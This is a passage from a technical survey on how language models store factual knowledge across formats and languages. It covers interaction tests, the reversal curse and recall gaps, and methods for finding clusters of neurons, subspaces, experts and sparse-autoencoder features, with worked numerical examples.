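Finally, the investigator has to confirm that the model can do the task in each context. One way is to put the fact in the prompt and ask about it in the same format. If the model still fails, the format is the problem, and its failures in that format are not evidence about how the fact is stored.

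### The interaction test

Even a model with a single store will score lower on some facts than others, and lower in some formats than others. In the simplest version of unified storage, these two effects add up, so changing the format changes the score by the same amount for every fact. An interaction is a departure from this pattern. The invented scores below are natural logarithms of the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. A score of 0 means a probability of 1, and lower scores mean lower probabilities.

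| | Context A | Context B | Change from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Fact 2, no interaction | −0.6 | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| Fact 2, interaction | −0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

The interaction contrast is the difference between A and B for fact 1, minus the same difference for fact 2. With the first version of fact 2, it is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0. Fact 2 is harder than fact 1 and context B is harder than context A, and these two differences fully account for the results. With the second version, the contrast is 1.0 − (−0.2) = 1.2. Context B now makes fact 1 harder to produce and fact 2 easier, which general difficulty cannot explain.

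Whether an interaction appears can depend on the scale. In the version without an interaction, the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.82 to 0.30 for fact 1 and from 0.55 to 0.20 for fact 2. Both fall by the same proportion, so there is no interaction in the logarithms. But the drops are 52 and 35 percentage points, so there is one in the raw probabilities. Easy facts cause a similar problem. If a model is nearly certain of one fact in both contexts and less sure of another, a harder format may lower only the second score, even if the network has one store. The contrast of 1.2 is more robust because the two facts move in opposite directions, which stays true however the scale is stretched.

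With many facts, investigators use an analysis of variance, which splits each score into an overall average, an effect of the fact, an effect of the context, an interaction between the two, and noise. They estimate the noise from the differences in score between wordings of the same question in the same context. If the interaction is larger than this noise would produce, context affects some facts differently from others.

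### When a model learns a fact in each format

Elhelo and colleagues applied this design to *OLMo-3-7B*, an open model whose developers published many intermediate versions, or checkpoints, from its training. They chose 230 facts, 46 from each of five relations: capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, the cities of company headquarters and the instruments musicians play. They tested each fact in six formats, with ten wordings per format. In three formats the model had to produce the answer by completing a sentence, filling in a blank or answering an open question. In the other three it had to recognise the answer by choosing among four options, choosing the incorrect one of two options, or judging a statement true or false.

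They followed the model through 105 checkpoints to see whether a fact learned in one format became available in the others. A fact emerges in a format at the first checkpoint where its average corrected score exceeds 0.6. A format emerges when at least a quarter of the facts pass this threshold. Write E(f, t) for the checkpoint where fact f emerges in format t, E(f, other) for the first checkpoint where it emerges in any other format, and E(t) for the checkpoint where the format itself emerges. If all formats draw on one store, then

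E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other), E(t)).

For example, the model became able to answer four-option multiple-choice questions about 99,000 steps into training. If it could answer an open question about the capital of France by then, it should have picked Paris from a list at that checkpoint. If it did so only much later, or never, the inequality fails.

Of 1,380 pairs of a fact and a format, the researchers excluded 349 that could not test the prediction. In 174 of these, the fact had emerged first in that format. The other 175 were failures in which, by the expected checkpoint, the model had lost either the fact in the other formats or its competence in the new one. This second exclusion removed only failures, which favours the single-store hypothesis, yet 47.9 per cent of the remaining 1,031 pairs violated the inequality. In the 32-billion-parameter version of the model, 50.3 per cent of 1,074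 pairs did. The smaller model's rate stayed close to 50 per cent with a threshold of 0.4 or 0.8, but the larger model's rate fell to 33.5 per cent at 0.8, so its result depends more on the threshold.

Some violations may only show that some formats are harder than others. When a fact emerged first in one of the two multiple-choice formats, it emerged on time in formats other than true-or-false only 3 to 42 per cent of the time. Even a model with a single store might hold a fact strongly enough to pick Paris from four cities but too weakly to name it unaided. The opposite failures are harder to explain this way. Among facts that the model could already supply when completing a sentence, 6 to 38 per cent failed to emerge on time in another format, depending on the format. But even these failures may partly reflect the low threshold for competence, because a format counts as emerged even when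 the model still fails on up to three quarters of the facts.

Elhelo and colleagues point out that the pairs that satisfied the inequality are not evidence of a single store either, because a model could learn separate copies of a fact at about the same time. The checkpoints from the main stage of training were about 14,000 steps apart, so the test would also miss a short delay between learning a fact in one format and learning it in another.

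The interaction between fact and format was significant at every checkpoint in the analysis of variance. In the final 7-billion-parameter model, it accounted for 23 per cent of the variance in scores, compared with 35 per cent for the fact, 3 per cent for the format and 39 per cent for differences between wordings. Early in training, when the model could not yet do most of the tasks, the interaction accounted for only 4 per cent.

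The 23 per cent figure comes from logarithms of the corrected scores, which give great weight to complete failures. The researchers added one ten-millionth to each score before taking the logarithm, so an answer at chance level scores about −16, while an improvement from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.6. A few facts that fail completely in one format could therefore produce much of the interaction. The result rules out a model in which the difficulties of facts and formats add up, but it is compatible with a single store that has a faulty access route for some facts in some formats. The researchers therefore went on to look for the parameters behind each format.

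### Facts learned in one language

Comparing languages avoids some of these difficulties, because the task stays the same. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built *ECLeKTic*, the factual test that Bajpai and colleagues later used, from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 languages in July 2023. A typical fact of this kind is that Tobias Meister usually dubs Brad Pitt into German, which German websites often mention and others rarely do. The test has 384 questions, each translated into the other 11 languages, and human annotators checked the translations.

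They report two scores. Overall success is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly in both the original language and the other language. The transfer score is the share of correct answers in the original language that the model also gets right in the other. The best model overall in early 2025, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, had an overall success of 41.6 per cent and a transfer score of 65.0 per cent. Its transfer score ranged from 23.5 per cent for Portuguese facts in Japanese to 100 per cent for German facts in Indonesian. Transfer could also differ by direction. Facts from Hindi articles transferred to other languages 78.6 per cent of the time on average, but facts from other languages transferred to Hindi only 59.6 per cent of the time.

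Hints raised the transfer score of the smaller Gemini 2.0 Flash from 62.3 per cent to 70.0 per cent when the prompt named the original language, and to 75.8 per cent when it gave the title of the article. Naming a language rarely gives away the answer, so the model probably had some of the missing facts in its weights but had failed to retrieve them. The score rose to 96.0 per cent when the prompt included the article itself, so the model could understand the questions and answer them in the other language.

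The transfer score has the selection bias described above, because it includes only the questions that a model happened to get right in the original language. Bajpai and colleagues found that the score was 53.5 per cent for one of OpenAI's two open models and 61 per cent for the other, but their Hardness Adjusted Transfer score, which avoids the bias, was about the same for both.

*ECLeKTic* also assumes that a fact without a Wikipedia article in some language is rare in the model's training data for that language, which nobody outside the developer can check. The experiment in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* doesn't need this assumption, because it kept the relevant people and things out of the Persian training data. The experiment also tested whether the facts that seemed to transfer were just easier. The model was right in Persian on only 24.4 per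 cent of the facts it did not know in English, well below its score on the facts it did know in English. The English model from which training started showed no such gap, so easy facts alone do not explain the gap.

Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, argue that most failures to transfer knowledge between languages come from low confidence, not from separate storage of knowledge for each language. If a model could not use a fact from Hindi texts when answering in Hebrew, its Hebrew answers would be guesses unrelated to its Hindi answer. If it could use the fact but with less confidence, its Hebrew answers would scatter around the Hindi one, and their average would be close to it. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded, the answers averaged 1991.7, give or take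 about 8 years, and the correct year is 1992.

To test this on the whole of *ECLeKTic*, they collected ten answers per question in each language and converted each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. For about 90 per cent of the questions, the average vectors for the original language and the other languages were about as close as those of two correct answers in different languages usually are. In a separate experiment, they translated each question but left the names of people and places in the original language. This recovered 60 to 70 per cent of the accuracy that Gemini 2.0 models had lost, which suggests that the failures often begin when a model does not recognise a name.

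These results are evidence against completely isolated stores of knowledge and for shared knowledge that is harder to access from some contexts. They are also consistent with separate copies of different strength. A model might learn a weak second copy of a fact from a few mentions in another language, and its answers in that language would then also scatter around the correct one.

### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

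Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia within a single language. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, meaning that they could supply a fact when given the text that originally preceded it, typically about 100 words. But these models failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent of the facts when they answered without reasoning first, and 11 to 12 per cent when they reasoned.

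The definitions exaggerate the difference between these figures. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four. A model that passes any task about any fact with a probability of 93 per cent, independently of the others, would encode 99.5 per cent of the facts and know only 75 per cent, although all the tasks are equally easy for it. The effect is smaller in practice because real results for the same fact are not independent, but the gap still does not directly measure how much a model has stored and cannot retrieve.

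Comparisons between kinds of facts are more informative. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least visited. It could recall 84.6 per cent of the encoded facts from the popular pages, but only 63.3 per cent of those from the obscure ones. Requiring four correct answers also widens this gap, but the gap still suggests that obscure facts depend more on the original context. Rewording the questions in more natural language had no detectable effect in 104 comparisons, so recall does not seem to depend on the exact words of the source.

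Size helped models more with encoding facts than with recalling them. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of facts the model did not encode fell from 85 to 23 per cent, but the share it encoded but could not recall without reasoning rose to as much as 40 per cent.

In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the models encoded but had failed to recall, compared with 5 to 20 per cent of the facts they did not encode. Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored. This is consistent with a single store that has several access routes, but also with separate compartments, because a model that reasons can restate the question in a form for which it has a copy of the answer.

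### The reversal curse

In the best-known failure of this kind, models trained on statements of the form "A is B" did not learn "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported this in *The Reversal Curse*, using invented celebrities so that the facts could not have appeared in the models' earlier training data. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) gives the example of Daphne Barrington, whom the training text describes as the director of "A Journey Through Time". After training on statements that put the name first, a model prompted with the description was no more likely to produce the right name than a random name.

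Models fail on reversed questions partly because of how they are trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks in a text, got about 80 per cent of a set of reversed questions right, while Llama, which learns only to predict the next token, got none. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions.

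The effect is much weaker for real facts in current models. Calderon and colleagues report that GPT-5 could recall 82.9 per cent of the facts it encoded when the question followed the order of the source text, and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. This is consistent with the original finding, because web texts often state real facts in both orders, while the invented facts appeared in only one.

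In multiple choice, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, and they were easier for nine. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have learned the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one. A simpler possibility is that the models learned only one direction and the options let them use it. If a question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and lists Oasis among the options, the model can start from "Oasis" and recall the club. It would then answer correctly even if it couldn't recall the band from the club. Reasoning, which reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 percentage points to 2, could help in the same way, by letting the model think of likely bands and check each one.

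## Finding clusters of neurons, subspaces and experts

An investigator cannot distinguish two copies of a fact from one copy with several access routes by behaviour alone, and so has to look inside the network for parts that might serve one context and not another. Neurons can be grouped by their connections or by their activity. Neurons connected by strong weights may form a group, whatever the network is processing, and neurons that respond to the same inputs may form a group even if no strong weights join them. Grouping by connections needs no prompts, so a poor choice of prompts cannot bias it, but it does not show what a group does. Grouping by activity links each group to a kind of input, but only among the inputs that the investigator tried.

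### Grouping neurons by their connections

To study the connections, an investigator treats the network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and each weight is a line between two points. The strength of a line is the absolute value of the weight. A good division of the neurons into groups keeps the strong lines inside groups and leaves only weak ones between them.

The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how far a division falls short of this. A group's volume is the sum of its neurons' total strengths, where a neuron's total strength is the sum of all the lines attached to it. Then

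n-cut = sum over groups of (strength of the lines leaving the group) / (volume of the group).

In a network of four neurons, a line of strength 9 connects a and b, another of strength 9 connects c and d, and one of strength 2 connects b and c. The total strengths are 9 for a, 11 for b, 11 for c and 9 for d. Splitting the neurons into ab and cd cuts only the weak line. Each group has a volume of 20, so the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. Splitting them into ac and bd cuts all three lines, and the n-cut is 20/20 + 20/20 = 2. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads out of it, which is 10 per cent for the first split and 100 per cent for the second.

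Another common measure is Q, which Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, optimises over the possible divisions of a network. It compares the strength inside the groups with the strength one would expect there if the lines were rewired at random and each neuron kept its total:

Q = sum over groups of [(share of all strength that lies inside the group) − (group's share of total volume)²].

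In the example, the split into ab and cd puts 45 per cent of the strength inside each group, and each group has half the volume, so Q = 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.4. The other split puts no strength inside either group, so Q = −0.5. Q is usually called "modularity", but a high Q does not show that the groups are removable modules.

Q subtracts the amount expected by chance, but that amount is correct only for a division chosen in advance. In practice, an algorithm searches a vast number of divisions and keeps the best. Even in a random graph, some sets of points happen to have more lines among them than average, and the search finds them. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* showed numerically and analytically that random graphs have modularity for this reason. An investigator therefore needs to compare the real network with a null model, by running the same search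 on randomised versions of the network and checking whether the real one scores higher.

The kind of randomisation also matters, because the rewiring behind Q allows a connection between any two neurons, while weights in a simple layered network join only neighbouring layers. Q also tends to merge small groups in a large network, because the strength expected between two small groups can be so low that a single connection between them looks like a strong tie. This is a drawback when searching for stored facts, which might occupy very few neurons.

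### What clusters of weights reflect

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, ran an early test with a null model that keeps each weight in its layer. They trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to classify small images, and removed 90 per cent of the weights in the later part of training. They then divided each network into 12 groups using spectral clustering, an approximate search for the division with the lowest n-cut. For comparison, they shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and divided the shuffled networks in the same way. Shuffling moves the weights without changing their values, so any difference in n-cut must come from their arrangement.

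The networks that learned to recognise handwritten digits had an average n-cut of 8.88, compared with 9.18 for their shuffled versions, which varied by only about 0.03. All five had a lower n-cut than every one of their 50 shuffles. Training with dropout, which switches off random units at each step, widened the difference to 8.35 against 9.25. The weights were clearly not arranged at random, but the groups were far from isolated. Dividing the n-cut by 12 shows that about 74 per cent of a typical group's connection strength led out of it in the networks trained without dropout, compared with 77 per cent in their shuffled versions.

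The result also depended on the type of network and the number of groups. Filan and colleagues trained 40 small convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across an image, and removed most of their weights as before. None had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffles. Six larger image networks trained by other researchers each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffles, though sometimes only slightly lower (4.125 against 4.185, for example). Filan and colleagues also divided the neurons of 40 fully connected networks into two groups instead of 12, and none of these networks had a clearly lower n-cut than its shuffles.

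If low n-cuts came from different regions handling different kinds of input, a network that had to handle two kinds should have an especially low n-cut. Filan and colleagues tested this by mixing the handwritten digits with pictures of vertical lines, which the network had to count. Networks given the mixture had an average n-cut of 7.96, between the 7.36 for lines alone and the 8.88 for digits alone. The researchers acknowledge that the line pictures were very artificial. This is still the experiment closest to a test of division by context, and they found no sign of such division.

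Processing parts of a single input in parallel had a clearer effect. In another experiment, each image contained two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. It could process each half separately before combining the results. The average n-cut was 8.46, compared with 9.18 for the shuffles. When both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, the averages were closer, at 8.92 and 9.04 respectively.

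Simple memorisation can also produce clusters. Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 images, too many to learn, the networks were no more clustered than their shuffles. With 3,000, all ten networks that were trained without dropout memorised the labels and had lower n-cuts than every shuffle. This data had no contexts to separate, so a network that stores information in clustered weights may not be dividing it by context.

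Clusters can even come from the starting weights. Before training some networks, the researchers randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then strengthened the connections between neurons with the same tag and weakened the others. After training and pruning, the digit networks had an n-cut of 5.75, against 9.20 for their shuffles, and were as accurate as usual. Training may have given these groups distinct functions, but the n-cut would have been low even if it had not. A null model does not rule out such structure without function, because it shows only that the structure is unlikely to come from chance placement of the weights.

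The graph also keeps only the absolute values of the weights, discarding the signs that context gating depends on. A ReLU gate uses weights of opposite sign to turn some units on and others off, but in the graph the context signal looks equally connected to both. In a transformer, it is also less obvious which neurons to connect in the graph, because almost any MLP neuron can influence almost any later one through the residual stream.

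### Grouping units by the tasks that engage them

Studies of activity avoid these problems by asking when each unit's output changes. Much of this work uses recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their own activations back in at each step. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained one recurrent network on 20 simple tasks modelled on experiments with animals, such as pointing towards a stimulus, pointing away from it, or remembering its direction during a delay. They compared how strongly each unit took part in two tasks using its fractional task variance:

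FTV = (variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B).

The variance is how much the unit's activation differs between trials of the same task. A unit with a variance of 0.9 in task A and 0.1 in task B has an FTV of 0.8. An FTV of 1 means the unit varies only in task A, −1 means it varies only in task B, and 0 means it varies equally in both.

FTV can mislead in two ways. A unit that is fully on throughout task A and off throughout task B has no variance in either task, even though it may signal which task the network is doing. And because FTV is a ratio, a unit whose activation barely changes can score 1 if all the change happens in one task. An investigator should therefore also check the unit's average activation and the size of its variance.

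Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, extended this approach to networks trained on 15 tasks. They split each task into periods, such as stimulus, memory and response, and measured every unit's variance in each period. They then grouped units with similar patterns of variance, and also grouped periods in which similar units were active.

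The groups corresponded more closely to the operations the network performed than to the tasks. Across several tasks, one group of units varied when the network had to respond immediately to a new stimulus, and another varied when it had to respond from memory. In tasks that required remembering a direction, the network reused the same pattern of activity to store it. A few task periods involved such unusual operations that some units were largely dedicated to them.

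Driscoll and colleagues ablated several of the groups in turn to see whether they mattered. Removing one group harmed only tasks with a delayed response. Removing another, whose activity varied mainly in tasks that required pointing away from the stimulus, left the activity in tasks that required pointing towards it almost unchanged. Some of these groups were therefore modules as well as clusters. Their boundaries were partly arbitrary, because the researchers had to choose how different two units in the same group could be. They also note that some groups combined units with different roles.

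A module active in one context, such as multiple choice, may therefore perform an operation that context requires without storing its own copy of the facts. Driscoll and colleagues' networks shared operations across tasks even when they had ample capacity, being nearly ten times larger and trained without noise. Howe and Wingate's language models, by contrast, seemed to relearn the same text for each vocabulary. One difference is that the tasks used the same inputs for the stimulus, whereas the vocabularies had no tokens in common.

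### When the units are the wrong place to look

Driscoll and colleagues found clear groups of units only in networks whose units cannot have negative outputs. In networks with tanh units, whose outputs range from −1 to 1, most units took part in many operations. The researchers found similar groupings of task periods in these networks, and concluded that the clusters still existed but did not line up with individual units.

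A network with two units shows how this can happen. Suppose the network needs a quantity p for task A and a quantity q for task B. If the first unit's activation is p + q and the second's is p − q, both units vary in both tasks, and removing either one damages both. But half the sum of the two activations is p, and half their difference is q, so an investigator can disable task A and leave task B intact by removing the sum and keeping the difference. The sum and the difference each correspond to a direction in activation space. In a larger network, a task may need several directions, which together make up a subspace.

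Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such subspaces in 256-unit networks that had learned 11 of these tasks. They compared a task that required pointing away from a stimulus with one that required picking the stronger of two. In networks with softplus units (a smooth version of ReLUs), 74 per cent of the units had an FTV above 0.5 or below −0.5, compared with 30 per cent in tanh networks.

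They then looked for a transformation of the activations that would put what task A needs in one set of coordinates, what task B needs in a second, and everything else in a third. The strictest version could only sort the existing units into the three sets. A looser version could also rotate the space, as in the example with p and q. The loosest could use any reversible linear map within a limit on how much it stretched the space, so the new directions no longer had to be at right angles. They trained the transformation so that a simple readout from each of the first two sets could produce the correct answers for that set's task.

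A subspace can contain enough information for a task without the network using it. So Saha and colleagues ran the network again on new trials, erased one subspace at every time step, and measured accuracy on both tasks. Their double dissociation index is the smaller of the two drops in accuracy on the task whose subspace was erased, minus the larger of the two drops on the other task, with a minimum of 0. If erasing A's subspace lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on A and 10 on B, and erasing B's lowers it by 50 on B and 5 on A, the index is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

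| How the activations were divided | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Directions from a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better assignment of units raised the tanh network's score only to 0.08. An investigator who examined only units would have concluded that the network was not modular, even though each task could be disabled with much less harm to the other.

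When two tasks shared much of their computation, the method mostly failed to separate them, as it should have, and the best score across all the settings was 0.05. This is evidence against the concern that a flexible enough transformation could separate anything. The search did somewhat favour flexible transformations, because the rotation started from the unit ranking, the general map started from the rotation, and the researchers kept the version that did best on a rough measure of separation.

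Saha and colleagues ran stricter controls on ten networks that received motion and colour information together and had to report one or the other, depending on a context signal. Neither sorting the units nor rotating the space separated the two decisions, but general linear maps separated them with an average index of 0.26. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01, so the separation depended on something in the networks.

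These networks also provide a clear case of structure without function. The researchers could read the strength of the motion from one direction in the activations, which accounted for 77 per cent of its variation (R² = 0.77). Yet removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a per cent, so the decision did not depend on that single direction.

In language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, Saha and colleagues looked for one subspace for grammar and another for meaning. They trained the transformation on sentences that shared either a grammatical pattern or a meaning, then checked whether each subspace placed the right kind of sentences close together. Sorting the units again worked worst, while rotations and general maps did much better. The researchers did not erase these subspaces, so the result shows that the two kinds of information can be separated but leaves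 open whether the models use them separately. The method also requires the investigator to specify both functions in advance, so it could test a suspected division, such as one between quiz questions and prose, but would not discover an unsuspected one.

### Experts in transformers

Mixture-of-experts models already divide neurons into groups, so researchers can test whether these groups have distinct functions before searching for new ones. In *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) looked for distinct functions in two Google models, Switch Transformer, which has built-in experts, and T5, which does not. For T5, they sorted the neurons in each layer into 16 groups based on correlations between them, without changing what the model computed.

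The researchers scored every neuron on 576 small classification problems by checking how well its highest activation in a text predicted the right label. Most of the problems involved telling apart two senses of a word, and eight involved broader language tasks. The other 39 each covered one factual relation, such as a country's capital, and tested whether the neuron could distinguish true triplets from triplets with one item replaced at random. For each problem, the researchers then took the top 1 per cent of neurons in each layer and checked whether these were concentrated in a few experts.

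If experts had no distinct functions, we would expect those neurons to be scattered among them at random. This null model turned out to be too lenient in one respect, because even random groups of neurons often seemed to specialise in word senses. When Zhang and colleagues divided Switch Transformer's neurons into such groups, the groups scored 0.226 on a measure of how often concentration occurred, compared with 0.354 for the real experts. The likely reason is that the same neurons do well on many related problems, so a group that gets many of these neurons by chance can appear to specialise in all of those problems. The gap was wider for factual knowledge, where random groups scored 0.052 and the real experts 0.260. In the untrained model, random groups scored close to zero throughout.

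Disturbing the 3 per cent of experts most closely associated with a function reduced performance on it almost to random guessing, and did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually chosen neurons. The experts' functions were largely settled after about 15 per cent of training, whereas individual neurons took about 75 per cent to settle. This suggests that a division can form early and accumulate details later, much as Blum and colleagues found that models learn to separate languages before they learn facts. But a "knowledge expert" is a group of neurons that matters for judging facts in general. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the same facts across formats or languages, so their experts could all belong to one store.

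### A model built to have clusters

A method for finding clusters also needs a positive control, a network known to contain them. If the method finds no clusters there, finding none elsewhere is only weak evidence that none exist. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a language model that can serve as this control. It has 14 billion parameters, of which about a billion are active for any token. Each mixture-of-experts layer has 128 experts. One is always active, and a router chooses among the other 127.

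In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, the router gives each expert a probability for each token and sends the token to the experts with the highest probabilities. EMO restricts this choice during training. The router first averages the probabilities over all the tokens in a document and selects the d experts with the highest averages. It must then choose each token's experts from this pool.

Suppose there are four experts, each token uses one, and the pool has room for two. The router gives the first token in a document probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and the second token 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5. The averages are 0.35, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.25, so the pool contains the first two experts. The second token would normally go to the fourth expert, but now it goes to the second, whose probability becomes 0.3 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. Over many documents, experts that often share a pool learn from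 the same kinds of text, even though no one labelled the topics. The pool size, d, varied at random from document to document during training, because a model trained with one pool size worked poorly with others.

These models are also trained with a penalty that encourages the router to use all the experts equally. If the penalty is calculated over only a few documents at a time, it pushes each document's tokens towards many different experts, which conflicts with the restriction. Wang and colleagues therefore calculated it over a much larger set of documents, so that the model could use all its experts overall but only some of them for each document.

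To test the result, they deleted all but the most relevant experts for each subject in a broad set of exam questions. They compared EMO with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model that had the same architecture and training data.

| Experts kept | Drop in accuracy, EMO | Drop in accuracy, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | about 1 point | about 10 points |
| 12.5% | about 3 points | about 15 points |

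Keeping a random selection of experts quickly reduced performance to chance, but a few example questions were enough to choose which experts to keep. The restriction seems to have made the complete EMO model slightly worse than the ordinary one. It scored up to 1.9 points lower on four of five groups of tests and 0.4 points higher on the fifth.

The comparison can test whether a method distinguishes a model with usable groups of experts from one without. But keeping one group and deleting the other experts tests only whether that group is sufficient for its subject. It doesn't test whether deleting the group would remove knowledge of that subject and leave knowledge of other subjects intact. The attention heads also stay in place and might hold some of the knowledge.

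EMO also cannot serve as a positive control for duplicated facts, because Wang and colleagues' tests do not show whether it has any. A document about French politics and one about travel in France might both mention that Paris is the capital, but use different pools of experts. The model could then learn the fact in two places, or in an expert that both pools include. In a preliminary experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a group of 32 experts further on its own and put it back into the full model. The full model improved, but less than the group had by itself, so the full model could use at least some of what the group learned.

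### Clusters of facts and clusters of words

Wang and colleagues also grouped tokens from the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents by which experts the router favoured for them. In the ordinary model, the groups corresponded to types of words, such as prepositions and definite articles, while in EMO they corresponded to subjects, such as health or American politics. Neither kind of group is a cluster of facts. The experts favoured for health texts, for example, may hold medical facts, but they may also handle medical vocabulary and the style in which people write about illness.

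The same confusion can arise in any model if the investigator's contexts differ in subject. Suppose all the quiz questions are about capital cities and all the prose is about musicians. A group of neurons with an average activation of 0.9 on the quiz and 0.1 on the prose might look like a store for quiz knowledge. The investigator can test the two missing combinations to see whether the group responds to subject or format. If its activation is 0.8 on prose about capitals and 0.2 on quiz questions about musicians, it responds to the subject. If these figures are reversed, it responds to the format.

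Keeping the subject constant is not enough to isolate a fact, because a group might respond to the words "France" and "Paris" wherever they appear. A better comparison uses sentences that contain the same words but differ in whether they state the fact correctly, such as "The capital of France is Paris and the capital of Italy is Rome" and "The capital of France is Rome and the capital of Italy is Paris". A group that responds equally to both is responding to the words rather than the fact. Zhang and colleagues' random replacements partly achieve this, but a replacement can be absurd, such as a musician in place of a capital, and a neuron could then respond to the error without encoding the fact.

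Investigators can also form the groups using one set of facts and check them on another set with different names. For example, a group of neurons that separates quiz questions from prose for European capitals can be tested on African ones. If the group still separates the two formats, it responds to the format, and if it doesn't, it probably depended on particular words or facts.

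## Grouping learned features by when they are active

Investigators can group the features of a sparse autoencoder, instead of neurons, by finding which ones tend to be active in the same texts. Unlike Saha and colleagues' search for subspaces, this method could reveal a division that nobody suspected.

### Counting which features fire together

The procedure starts with a sparse autoencoder for one layer of the model. Its encoder turns an activation vector into a list of feature strengths z, and its decoder rebuilds the vector as

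reconstruction = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + b,

where each d is the direction of one feature and b is a constant vector. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible while keeping most of the strengths at zero. Some autoencoders do this with a penalty on active features. Others, known as TopK autoencoders, keep only the k strongest.

The investigator runs a large collection of text through the model, splits the text into windows, and records which features fire in each window. A feature fires when its strength exceeds a threshold. For each pair of features, the investigator counts the windows in which both fire, only the first fires, only the second fires, and neither fires. An affinity measure combines these four counts into one number. Spectral clustering, which Filan and colleagues used on weights, then divides the features into groups, using the affinities as connection strengths.

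One common affinity measure is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables:

phi = (both × neither − first only × second only) / √(first fires × first silent × second fires × second silent).

The phi coefficient of two features is 1 if they always fire in the same windows of text, 0 if they fire independently, and negative if they fire together less often than they would by chance. Suppose each window is a whole document and that, in 100 documents, a feature for France and a feature for cities both fire in 18, each fires alone in 2, and neither fires in 78. Each feature fires in 20 documents and is silent in 80, so phi is (18 × 78 − 2 × 2) / (20 × 80) = 1,400 / 1,600 = 0.875.

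Now suppose that 25 of the documents are about travel in Europe and that neither feature fires outside them. Within these 25, both features fire in 18, each fires alone in 2, and neither fires in 3. Phi for these 25 documents is (18 × 3 − 2 × 2) / (20 × 5) = 50 / 100 = 0.5. Much of the original association came from the 75 documents on other topics, in which neither feature fired.

A shared topic can even create the whole association between two features. If both had fired in 16 travel documents, each had fired alone in 4, and neither had fired in 1, they would be independent within the topic. Phi would be 0 for the travel documents but still 0.75 over all 100 documents.

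Other affinity measures handle the silent documents differently. The table applies five of them to the original example.

| Measure | Calculation | All 100 documents | 25 travel documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | As above | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| Simple matching | Share of documents in which both fire or both are silent | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Jaccard | Both, divided by documents in which at least one fires | 0.82 | 0.82 |
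| Dice | Twice both, divided by the sum of the two features' totals | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Overlap | Both, divided by the total of the rarer feature | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The last three stay constant because they ignore documents in which neither feature fires, but topic still affects them. In the version where the features are independent within the topic, the Jaccard score is 0.67 in both columns, even though only the topic links the features. Simple matching can also mislead, because it gives a score of 0.98 to two features that each fire in 1 of every 100 documents and never fire together.

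### The code and mathematics lobe

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known result of this kind in *The Geometry of Concepts*. They used a published autoencoder with about 16,000 features for layer 12 of *Gemma-2-2b*, a small open model from Google. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a varied public collection of text, through the model in windows of 256 tokens, with at most four windows per document. They grouped features that tended to be active together and called the groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

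When the features were divided into two lobes, one was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three lobes, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and another mainly for scientific papers. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five affinity measures in the table.

The researchers then tested whether features in the same lobe also had similar directions. They grouped the features again by direction alone and compared the two groupings using adjusted mutual information, which measures how much knowing a feature's group in one helps predict its group in the other, beyond chance. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction and tested it on features left out of its training. Phi gave the best match on both tests.

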